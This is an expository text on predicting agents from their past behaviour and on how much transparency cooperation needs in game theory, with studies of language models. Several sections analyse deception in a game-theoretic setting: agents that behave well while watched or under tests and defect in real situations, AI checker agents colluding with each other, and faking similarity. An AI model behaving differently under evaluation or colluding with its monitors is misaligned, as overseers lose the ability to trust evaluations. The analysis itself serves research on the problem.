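Any bundle with more than 4 apples that the agent can afford now would have cost less than 10 at the old prices. The agent could have bought it then with money to spare but chose 4 apples and 6 pears, so it strictly preferred those. Buying such a bundle now, when it can still afford 4 apples and 6 pears, would contradict that preference. A consistent agent therefore buys at most 4 apples.

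Any number of apples from 0 to 4 remains possible. An agent that always eats two apples with three pears will buy the old bundle again, while an agent that treats the two fruits as interchangeable could have bought any mixture at equal prices and will now buy 14 pears. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function explains any finite set of purchases that passes the consistency test. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to use such data to forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for preferences.

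The constraint depends on how much the new options overlap with the old ones. If the agent's income had risen to 22 instead of 14, every bundle that spent all its income would have cost at least 11 at the old prices. The agent could not have afforded any of these bundles before, so its earlier purchase would rule out none of them.

If an agent bought 5 apples with the income of 14, no candidates would remain. The observer would then know that its assumption was wrong, but not why. The agent might choose inconsistently, or its tastes might have changed between the two purchases, a common objection to revealed preference.

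Games add another difficulty because an action can depend on what the agent expects the other player to do. A selfish player with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs defects whatever it expects. A friendly player that ranks mutual cooperation highest may also defect if it expects the other player to defect. A record of defections fits both, so the observer cannot infer the player's preferences without knowing something about what it expected.

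### Opponents with few states

Limiting the size of an agent's procedure also makes a finite record of its behaviour informative. Suppose a tester plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, always defects, plays tit-for-tat, or plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Each of these strategies is a finite automaton with at most two states.

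If the tester cooperates in every round and the opponent does too, the tester can rule out only the unconditional defector. The other three strategies remain possible no matter how many rounds they play. But all three will cooperate in the next round, so the tester can predict its opponent's action without knowing which strategy it faces.

To separate them, the tester can defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2:

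| Opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | C | C | C |
| Always defects | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D |

No two rows are the same, so the tester knows its opponent's strategy by the end of round 3. Suppose that it cooperates in round 3 if it still can't tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger, and otherwise plays as well as it can against the strategy it has identified, except that it keeps cooperating with tit-for-tat to the end. We can compare this with a cautious player that cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects:

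| Opponent | Cautious player's total | Tester's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 200 | 299 | +99 |
| Always defects | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 200 | 198 | −2 |
| Grim trigger | 200 | 1 | −199 |

An agent can defect to test whether its opponent is playing grim trigger or cooperating unconditionally. If the opponent is playing grim trigger, the agent finds this out but loses all future cooperation. The test is worthwhile only if an unconditional cooperator is at least about twice as likely as grim trigger. An agent that first defects in round 100 avoids punishment but learns nothing from defecting.

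A test can also make other tests impossible. Once the tester has triggered the opponent's permanent defection, it cannot find out whether the opponent would have defected in round 50 anyway. Edward Moore showed in 1956 that some machines have a starting state that no single experiment can reveal, even though for any two possible starting states, some experiment can tell them apart.

### How many rounds it takes

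The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of states. A description of an automaton for this game specifies an action for each state and a next state for each of the opponent's two moves. With *n* states and a fixed starting state, there are (2*n*²)^*n* such descriptions, or 64 for two states and about 10^23 for ten.

Even so, a learner that gives all the ten-state descriptions equal weight can predict wrongly at most 76 times, by the halving argument for Bayesian learning. But it may still not have identified its opponent. For example, an automaton with only 21 states can defect until the learner has played one particular sequence of 20 moves, and then cooperate forever. The learner may correctly predict defection in every round without ever finding the sequence. To be sure of finding it, the learner would have to play all 2^20 sequences, which takes more than a million rounds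 even if they overlap as much as possible.

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) estimates that the number of queries needed to identify an automaton is proportional to its number of states times its number of actions. That product is only 42 for the opponent with the secret sequence, so the estimate is far too low for the worst case. The efficient method that Dana Angluin published in 1987 relies on a teacher who says whether a proposed automaton is correct and gives a counterexample if it is not, and a player in a repeated game has no such teacher.

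Simple opponents can be much easier to learn. In *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, a neural network learned tit-for-tat perfectly from its first ten games and then cooperated for at least 100 more. It could not perfectly learn an opponent that randomised. If an opponent cooperates with a fixed probability, no finite record of its moves would rule out either action. Estimating that probability with 95% confidence takes about 385 observations to get within 5 percentage points and about 9,600 to get within 1 point.

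Learning an opponent's automaton is harder when the opponent is also learning. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) discusses algorithms by David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch that learn an opponent's automaton and then calculate the best reply. The learner must be strictly more powerful than its opponent, because its own procedure includes both learning the automaton and calculating the reply. A learning rule can itself be written as an automaton, but that automaton may need an enormous number of states. Two such learners therefore cannot each treat the other as a small automaton, and it is unclear whether they would converge to an equilibrium.

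### A known goal

An observer may know an agent's goal without knowing anything about its size. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making them. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to succeed. The term comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence and had it rejected by an editor who said that nobody could write that story.

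A second player, RandomBlue, helps show what the programmers knew. Suppose a spectator gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. The spectator then assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. The spectator can hold both beliefs because they can't calculate where each possible sequence of moves would lead.

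When a surprising move looks bad, the spectator should also consider which player made it. The move is probably a mistake if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the spectator has probably missed why it is good.

*Belief in Intelligence* similarly compares Kasparov with a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". A poor player trying to predict either man's next move can only guess which move is best, so he makes the same guess for both. The belief that Kasparov is the better player can still be tested, because it implies that he will probably beat Mr. G.

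Suppose an agent's past games show that it plays chess very well, and its goal is to win. It could be using any of the procedures that play this well. These procedures may choose different next moves, but almost all of them would beat a weak player. The agent's record and goal therefore constrain the outcome of the game much more than the next move. They also rule out some actions that have nothing to do with chess. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot foresee a strong chess program's moves but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

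A known goal determines the action when there is only one way to achieve it. If a competent player at noughts and crosses can win immediately on only one square, an observer can be confident the player will choose it. According to LessWrong's entry, agents can be predictable in simple, closed domains where the observer already knows the best play.

Knowing an agent's goal is less useful for predicting the outcome when its opponent is equally powerful. Deep Blue is likely to beat a novice because it is much stronger. If two players are equally strong and both want to win, an observer cannot predict the winner from their goals.

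### Is a known goal enough for cooperation?

In acausal trade, two agents that cannot communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* lists several ways they might predict this, such as knowing each other's source code, having similar minds, or simulating each other. It then claims more broadly that each agent only needs to know, with some probability, that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function and can make use of resources.

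The argument for this claim is based on symmetry. If one agent could get the best result by defecting, so could the other, and both would end up with the lower payoffs of mutual defection. According to the entry, it is optimal for both to cooperate under certain assumptions.

These assumptions include more than a goal and the power to pursue it. For example, two agents with unlimited computing power play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both want the highest payoff. One follows causal decision theory and defects. The other cooperates because it treats its own choice as strong evidence about what the first will do. Neither miscalculates, so an observer who knows only their goals and their power cannot rule out either action.

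The symmetry argument works if both agents are certain to make the same choice. But to know that, each agent must know that the other reasons similarly, which the entry lists separately.

The entry also gives an example in which one agent values time and the other values space. Each may find itself in a universe rich in what the other wants, where it could run the other agent's program as a favor. According to the entry, they will trade if each concludes that the best outcome arises when the other has the "trading" feature. The time-loving agent can't conclude this just from knowing that the other values space, because the space-loving agent might do no favors for anyone, in which case the time-loving agent would gain nothing by doing one for it.

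When programs can read each other's code, the players' utility functions alone also don't determine which program is best for a player, because that depends on which program the other player submits. For the same underlying game, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two FairBots with large enough budgets.

An observer who knows the other agent's goal can tell which favors that agent would value. If the other agent is competent, the observer can also rule out any trade that the other agent expects would leave it worse off than not trading. But the observer needs further evidence that the other agent will do its part of a trade.

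### Situations that never arise

An agent's past behaviour constrains what it will do in a new situation only if we make assumptions about how that situation relates to the ones it has already met. Play can also settle into a pattern in which the important situation never arises, so the record doesn't show what the agent would do there.

Suppose player 2 defects in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies player 1's last move. Player 1 believes that player 2 always defects, so player 1 always defects too. Player 1 predicts player 2's move correctly in every round but is wrong about how player 2 would respond to cooperation. If player 1 cooperated once, it would lose 1 in that round, and player 2 would cooperate in the next. Each could then earn 2 per round.

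Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term self-confirming equilibrium for such cases in 1993. Each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything the player observes but may be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise. In the example, player 2 correctly believes that player 1 always defects, so player 2 has no reason to change either. If the players care enough about the future, this is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would gain by switching to a strategy that cooperates.

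Exploring would correct player 1's belief, but a player that acts on its current beliefs may see no reason to explore. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* reports simulations with a limited variant of AIXI. One version never learned to cooperate with 2-tit-for-tat. Defecting already gave it a fairly high reward, which discouraged exploration. Even when it started to explore in one round, it did not always continue correctly in the next. A different algorithm, which explored more, learned to cooperate with the harder 3-tit-for-tat.

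Exploring more can help or hurt an agent, and the agent can't tell from its record which will happen. The player that tries cooperating needs only one move to discover a willing partner, but the tester that provokes grim trigger loses 199.

### Agents that know they are watched

We have so far assumed that the opponent's procedure does not depend on what the observer would conclude from the record. But an agent that knows it is being watched may choose its actions partly to influence what the observer believes.

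Suppose two players will play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and then one more with all payoffs multiplied by 100. The observer will cooperate in the large game only if its opponent has cooperated in all ten small ones. Against a cooperating observer, an opponent gains an extra 1 by defecting in a small round and an extra 100 by defecting in the large one. By cooperating ten times, it gives up at most 10 and keeps the chance to gain the extra 100. Ten cooperative rounds are therefore consistent with both an honest cooperator and an opponent waiting to defect in the large game. The observer would need more than 100 small rounds for the lost gains alone to make this deception unprofitable.

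The observer can learn more from actions that a deceptive agent would have reason to avoid, and from situations in which the agent does not know it is being watched or cannot tell which round matters. But more of the same data will not expose a deviation that changes nothing the observer sees.

Researchers have built learning agents that influence each other in this way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA, a 2018 method in which an agent uses an explicit model of its opponent to account for how its own actions will change what the opponent learns. M-FOS, from 2022, shapes an opponent's learning without such a model. Such an agent chooses its actions partly to influence its opponent's future play, so an opponent that is learning cannot treat those actions as samples of a fixed strategy.

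### Language models predicting each other

Language models are a practical way to test prediction from past behaviour, because researchers can collect thousands of a model's answers and train another model on them. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer or whether it would be an even number. They trained one model on facts about its own answers, trained a second model on the same facts, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

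| Model to be predicted | Llama 70B's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable of the two. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

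Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behaviour by self-simulation, internally computing its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then extracting the property it was asked about. This involves no regress, because the hypothetical prompt is different from and simpler than the question the model is currently answering. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write, because they probably cannot generate such outputs internally before answering.

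Llama's advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" or something similar. Using a record of Llama's past answers, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, while always guessing the most common behavior would have been right 50% of the time.

Later researchers have disputed what the self-prediction advantage means. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues argue that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is only the extreme case. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behavior more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger.

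*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared several sources of information for predicting models' behaviour, across nine evaluations and 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer under pressure in different academic subjects. They scored predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is no relationship.

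| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, from its record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The average behavior of the other models under the same conditions | 0.53 |

The outside model made better use of the record than the model that produced it. The average of the other models did better still, though the comparison is not quite equal because the average used measurements from the conditions being predicted. The average also worked only where models behave alike. Its correlation was 0.83 on an evaluation of how well models solve problems in different subjects, but −0.09 on one evaluation of policy violations by AI agents, where models differ much more. The outside model with the record did no better on that evaluation, at −0.12.

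Blandfort and Pawar also trained each model on records of its own behavior. This could improve the model's predictions of that behavior, but it also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before training.

A small change to a situation can make an agent's past behaviour a misleading guide to its next action. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function that returns random numbers. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of those numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. Both versions of the code do the same thing, so an observer who had seen only the responses to the first might reasonably have expected the same error with the second.

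Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading a model's internal activity helps to predict the effect of such changes. They gave an AI agent a transcript of the model's behavior and a proposed change to the prompt, and let it use one of three tools for reading that activity. None of the tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone. Their outputs usually described both the feature that the change would affect and the behavior, but rarely how the two were connected. One tool's outputs included an explicit statement of cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the change altered the behavior.

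## How much must agents see of each other before they can cooperate?

### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Two FairBots with large enough budgets cooperate because each can read the other's full code. If neither could see anything, both would do best to defect. Duclaux and colleagues study the cases in between, where a transparency map gives each program only a belief about which of several candidates it is facing.

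For each candidate, a program works out what it would do if it were certain of facing that candidate. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its caution.

Suppose FairBot, with α = 0.8, believes its opponent is another FairBot with probability 0.6, CooperateBot with probability 0.3 and DefectBot with probability 0.1. It would cooperate with FairBot and CooperateBot, whose total probability of 0.9 exceeds α, so it cooperates. If the opponent is really DefectBot, FairBot earns −1. With only a belief about its opponent, FairBot loses its guarantee against exploitation, because a proof about one candidate doesn't apply to a different program.

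### Deviations that the opponent cannot detect

Some information about an opponent makes no difference to what the players can achieve. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, there must be a replacement program that takes that action on that belief and about which the opponent receives the same belief as before.

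They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure equilibria (those in which neither player randomises over programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the underlying game. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and that player 1's program plays *a* while player 2's plays *b*.
2. Let *x* be player 1's best reply to *b* in the underlying game. Player 1 can switch to a program that plays *x* on the belief it now receives and that looks the same to player 2's program.
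3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*. Player 1 now gets the payoff from playing *x* against *b*.
4. Since the original programs were in equilibrium, this switch cannot be a gain. So *a* was already a best reply to *b*.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so *a* and *b* form a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

Conversely, the players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the underlying game by submitting programs that ignore their input and play the equilibrium actions.

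In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a player can change its program's action without changing the program's length, style or origin, only mutual defection is left, however much the programs learn about those features.

The condition is demanding because every group of programs that look alike to the opponent must contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four groups. When programs read each other's full code, each group contains only one program, so neither player can deviate undetected and cooperation becomes possible.

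### Tests and real situations

Duclaux and colleagues apply this idea to an observer who sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs. A player can then submit a program that gives the same answers on those inputs and does anything on the others. The tests constrain the program's behavior in a real interaction only if the program cannot distinguish the real input from a test. They note that the same concern arises with AI models that can recognise evaluations.

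Suppose A cooperates only if B's program has cooperated in each of *n* tests. A deceptive program cooperates when it recognises a test and defects otherwise. It recognises each test independently with probability *s*, so it passes all of them with probability *s*^*n*. It earns 3 if it passes, so its expected payoff is 3*s*^*n*, while an honest cooperator earns 2.

If *s* is 0.9, deception is worthwhile against three tests, with an expected payoff of 2.19, but not against four, where the payoff is 1.97. If *s* is 0.99, A needs 41 tests to deter deception. If the program recognises every test, no number of tests is enough, but making them more realistic can still help.

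### Where cooperation begins

To find out how much transparency cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria of a program game with eight programs. Their behavior with full information is as follows:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| FairBot | If it proves that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | Unless it proves that the opponent defects against it |
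| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with Copy |

The experiment uses two families of signals. In both, the belief gives the most weight to the true opponent and less to candidates further from it. In the behavioral family, the distance between two programs is the number of opponents, out of the eight, against which they act differently. In the syntactic family, it is the number of changes needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

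Duclaux and colleagues compare the two families on a transparency scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be any of the eight programs, and an observer sees one program drawn at random from the belief. The transparency level is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this observation removes. Identifying one of eight programs takes 3 bits, so a level of 0.14 leaves about 2.6 bits, as if six equally likely candidates remained. A level of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as three candidates would.

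For each level of caution, there is a threshold for how much agents must see of each other, below which no equilibrium is fully cooperative. At or above that threshold, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists at every value tested, in steps of 0.01.

| Caution α | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
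| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioral signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but full cooperation becomes possible at 0.48. Programs with α = 1 require certainty, so they can cooperate only at full transparency.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of behavioral transparency. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every simulated population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation. Below it, nearly all ended in mutual defection, but in three narrow ranges the populations cycled without settling, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time.

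The table of outcomes between the eight programs explains the threshold for α = 0.8. At the threshold, a program facing TitForTatBot receives a belief that assigns probability of about 0.65 to TitForTatBot, 0.11 each to FairBot and EBot, 0.05 each to CooperateBot and DBot, and the rest to the other three. FairBot would cooperate with TitForTatBot, FairBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities add up to just over 0.8. With slightly less transparency, the total drops below 0.8, so FairBot defects against TitForTatBot, while TitForTatBot still cooperates with FairBot. A player could then earn 3 instead of 2 by switching from TitForTatBot to FairBot. Just above the threshold, this gain disappears and two TitForTatBots are in equilibrium. Two FairBots with the same caution would keep defecting against each other until transparency reached about 0.58.

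The threshold therefore depends on details of the eight programs and on the rule they use to respond to beliefs. Since the true opponent always has the highest probability, a program that used only the most probable candidate would identify its opponent correctly at any transparency above 0. The programs in the experiment instead add up probabilities and compare the total with α, which also helps explain why cooperation appears so abruptly.

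The results at low transparency also show that ruling out undetectable deviations is not enough for cooperation. At any transparency level above 0, each of the eight programs gives its opponent a different belief, so neither player has undetectable deviations. Yet no fully cooperative equilibrium exists until transparency reaches the threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues tried other lists of programs only under full transparency. They tested four lists, each with seven to twelve programs. With three of the lists, every simulated population reached full cooperation, and with the fourth, 97.5% did. Nobody has yet checked how much the thresholds for partial transparency would change with a different list.

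The thresholds also depend on an assumption about how FairBot acts against DBot and EBot. Its action in both cases depends on whether a proof that a search fails can fit within the same budget as the search, which is an open question. The main results rest on the assumption that it cannot. If it can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency and then disappear before returning for good, so more information can sometimes remove cooperation.

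Cooperation between the programs is not always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI agents meant to check each other's work might collude instead. The designer of such a system might want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### A single similarity score

A belief over eight programs is still quite a detailed signal. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies programs that observe only one number, which measures how different the two programs are.

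In its main example, each player chooses a threshold θ, and their program cooperates if the difference it observes between the two thresholds is at most θ. The observed difference is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus a random error, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and separately for each player. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the true difference is 0.25. The program with threshold 0.5 cooperates if its error is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and the other program cooperates half the time.

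If both players choose θ = 1, both programs always cooperate, and this is an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount *d*. The true difference is now *d*, so player 1's program cooperates only if its error is at most 1 − 2*d*, and player 2's cooperates if its error is at most 1 − *d*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, so player 1 expects

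3(1 − *d*) − (1 − 2*d*) = 2 − *d*.

Player 1 saves 2*d* by cooperating less but loses 3*d* because player 2's program cooperates less too. Player 1 also loses by raising the threshold, because player 1 goes on cooperating while player 2 cooperates less. By the same calculation, this kind of equilibrium is possible only if the benefit of receiving cooperation is at least twice the cost of giving it.

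Any common threshold above 0 and up to 1 is also an equilibrium, so the players may cooperate only part of the time. If both thresholds are 0 or below, both programs always defect, and if only one player changes, that player gains nothing.

A single bit of information about each other can be enough for agents to cooperate, if it reports exactly the deviations that matter. The paper proves that for any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax value, some two-valued difference signal supports that outcome in equilibrium. For instance, the signal can be 0 when both players submit the intended programs and 1 otherwise, and each program can punish its opponent whenever it sees a 1. However, someone has to construct this signal for the particular pair of programs, and it can support unfair outcomes as well as fair ones.

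Signals that measure similarity more naturally lead to fairer outcomes. The paper considers symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, like the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. It assumes that the signal treats the players alike, tends to be lowest when a program faces a copy of itself, and reveals little about programs that are very different. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium must give both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for both. The main idea of the proof is that a player who gets less than the other can do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

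The paper also tests whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. The researchers used a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are both complicated functions that a network must learn to produce. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. Two networks took turns learning to do as well as possible against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.3.

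In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate at low values of the difference signal and defect at high ones. The two networks in each pair then took turns learning as before, and 26 of the 28 pairs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.8, and the average gap between the two networks in a pair was 0.04.

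So cooperative equilibria of this kind exist even in a complicated game, but the networks needed help to find them. If one network always defects, the other gains nothing by responding to similarity. Even the successful pairs quickly became less cooperative once they began training against each other.

### Similarity scores for language models

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told language models how similar they were to the other player and then asked them to choose an action. They tested nine models in the Prisoner's Dilemma with similarity scores from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and sampled each decision ten times.

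When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at a similarity score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o randomised at every score and cooperated only slightly more often as the score rose.

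The score here does not depend on what the model is about to do, unlike the difference signal between programs. A model that defects at a score of 90% does not lower the score, so its defection can't be detected. An agent that considers only what its action causes should therefore defect whatever the score. According to Kundu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way. The models that cooperated often argued that a similar player would probably make the same choice. This argument became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. The models rarely showed concern for the players' joint welfare, so they apparently cooperated because they thought it was best for themselves.

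Even an agent that treats its own choice as evidence has to decide what a score of 50% means. It could mean that the other player makes the same choice half the time and the opposite choice otherwise. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is then worthwhile only if the score is above 2/3. It could also mean that the other player matches the agent's choice half the time and defects otherwise. Defecting then always earns 0, while cooperating with a score of *x* earns an average of 3*x* − 1, so any score above 1/3 is enough. Kundu and colleagues found models using both interpretations, though the second was more common.

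Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium concept based on similarity. Both players use the same strategy, and each assumes that if it switched strategies, the other would make the same switch with probability *b*. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, and when *b* is 1 the players choose whichever shared strategy is best for both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a cooperating player who switches to defecting expects 3(1 − *b*), so cooperation is an equilibrium if *b* is at least 1/3. Many of the models seem to reason this way, but Kundu and colleagues do not claim that a rational agent ought to.

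The researchers based the similarity scores on comparisons of the models' answers to existing tests of knowledge, moral judgment, personality and decision theory. They also told the models which test a score came from, but this made surprisingly little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated a score based on coin tosses or die rolls as irrelevant, and even these two sometimes cooperated when that score was 100%. Three models also cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

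Models that judged similarity for themselves tended to overestimate it. The models gave very different answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, and almost always defected when Kundu and colleagues told them how little they agreed. Models that instead read each other's answers and reasoning rated each other as highly similar and cooperated much more. With scores based on moral judgment or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain over mutual defection.

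The experiment suggests that a similarity score can lead current models to cooperate, but it doesn't show that they do so for good reasons. Cooperation was much harder in a game with more than two players. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference rather than similarity.

### Partly visible intentions

People can also cooperate because others may notice what they intend to do. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) places theories based on this idea between ordinary game theory, where the players' decisions are independent, and perfect prediction, where everyone correctly anticipates every decision.

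The philosopher David Gauthier called people translucent in this sense in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He compared straightforward maximisers, who defect whenever it pays, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they take to be constrained maximisers too. Suppose a share *r* of the population is constrained. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability *p* and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one wrongly cooperates with probability *q*. With the payoffs used here, a constrained maximiser expects 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* and a straightforward one expects 3*rq*. Being constrained is therefore better if

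*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(2*r*).

The visibility that cooperation requires depends on how many others are already disposed to cooperate. If half the population is constrained in this way, successful recognition has to be more than twice as likely as being fooled. If only one person in ten is constrained, recognition has to be more than six times as likely.

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) describe two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm a little, say 1, and being sued costs it much more, say 20, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board first, and the decision may leak. If each firm believes that the other would respond to a leak by suing too, neither will sue as long as the chance of a leak is above 5%. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries may even benefit from spying on each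 other.

In their theory, each player has beliefs about what the others would do if it changed its own strategy. If these beliefs can be anything, common belief in rationality rules out a strategy only if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some alternative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can earn 2 and defecting may earn only 0, so a rational player may cooperate. The players do not need to know each other's plans, as they do in a program game.

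Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use this idea to explain why people often cooperate in one-off anonymous experiments. Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate with probability *q* and would notice a decision to defect with probability *v*, in which case the other would defect too. Cooperating gives an expected payoff of 3*q* − 1, and defecting gives 3*q*(1 − *v*). Cooperating is therefore better if

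3*qv* > 1.

If the player is certain that the other intends to cooperate (*q* = 1), a chance of detection above 1/3 is enough. If *q* is 1/2, the chance of detection must be above 2/3. If *q* is less than 1/3, even certain detection is not enough.

The players in these experiments used computers and could not see each other, so they had no chance of detecting each other's intentions. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring expectations from everyday life, where faces and behavior reveal some intentions. They cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. Their theory also fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is larger. But in this setting it attributes cooperation to a mistaken belief, and a player who learned that detection was impossible would have no reason to keep cooperating.

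### Faked similarity

An agent that cooperates only with similar agents gives others a reason to appear similar. If a defector can pass as a copy with probability *f*, its expected payoff is 3*f*, so faking is worthwhile whenever *f* is above 2/3. If it can always pass as a copy, others can't detect its deviation, and cooperation that depends on apparent similarity can't be an equilibrium.

It may be easy to write a program whose code resembles another's but which behaves differently. CupodBot is FairBot with the two actions exchanged, yet when they play each other, CupodBot always cooperates and FairBot always defects. More generally, a player could copy a cooperative program and change only the line that chooses the final action.

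One reply is to measure how similarly the programs make the present choice. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* assumes a credible signal of this similarity, which a trusted mediator with access to both programs might provide. The players can then change the signal only by changing their programs' behavior, so a program that defects against its copies cannot pass as one that cooperates with them. The paper also suggests that agents might see that their programs come from the same code base. This is weaker evidence, since two identical language models can act differently when given different instructions.

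Another reply is to avoid relying on similarity. FairBot looks for a proof of what its opponent does, so an opponent cannot fool it by seeming similar. This guarantee requires access to the opponent's full code.

The language model experiments give some reason to take the objection seriously. The models could not check the scores, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that the prompt attributed to random noise. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate such agents, and advise against using signals that nobody can verify. People may be vulnerable too. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study that found people are more helpful to a stranger who supposedly shares their birthday.

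### A small shared contract

Vladimir Nesov has proposed that large agents need not predict each other in detail. Instead, they can both follow a "contract", a small computation that each allows to influence its actions. Laws, social norms and moral principles similarly govern a small part of what each person does, but in the same way for many people.

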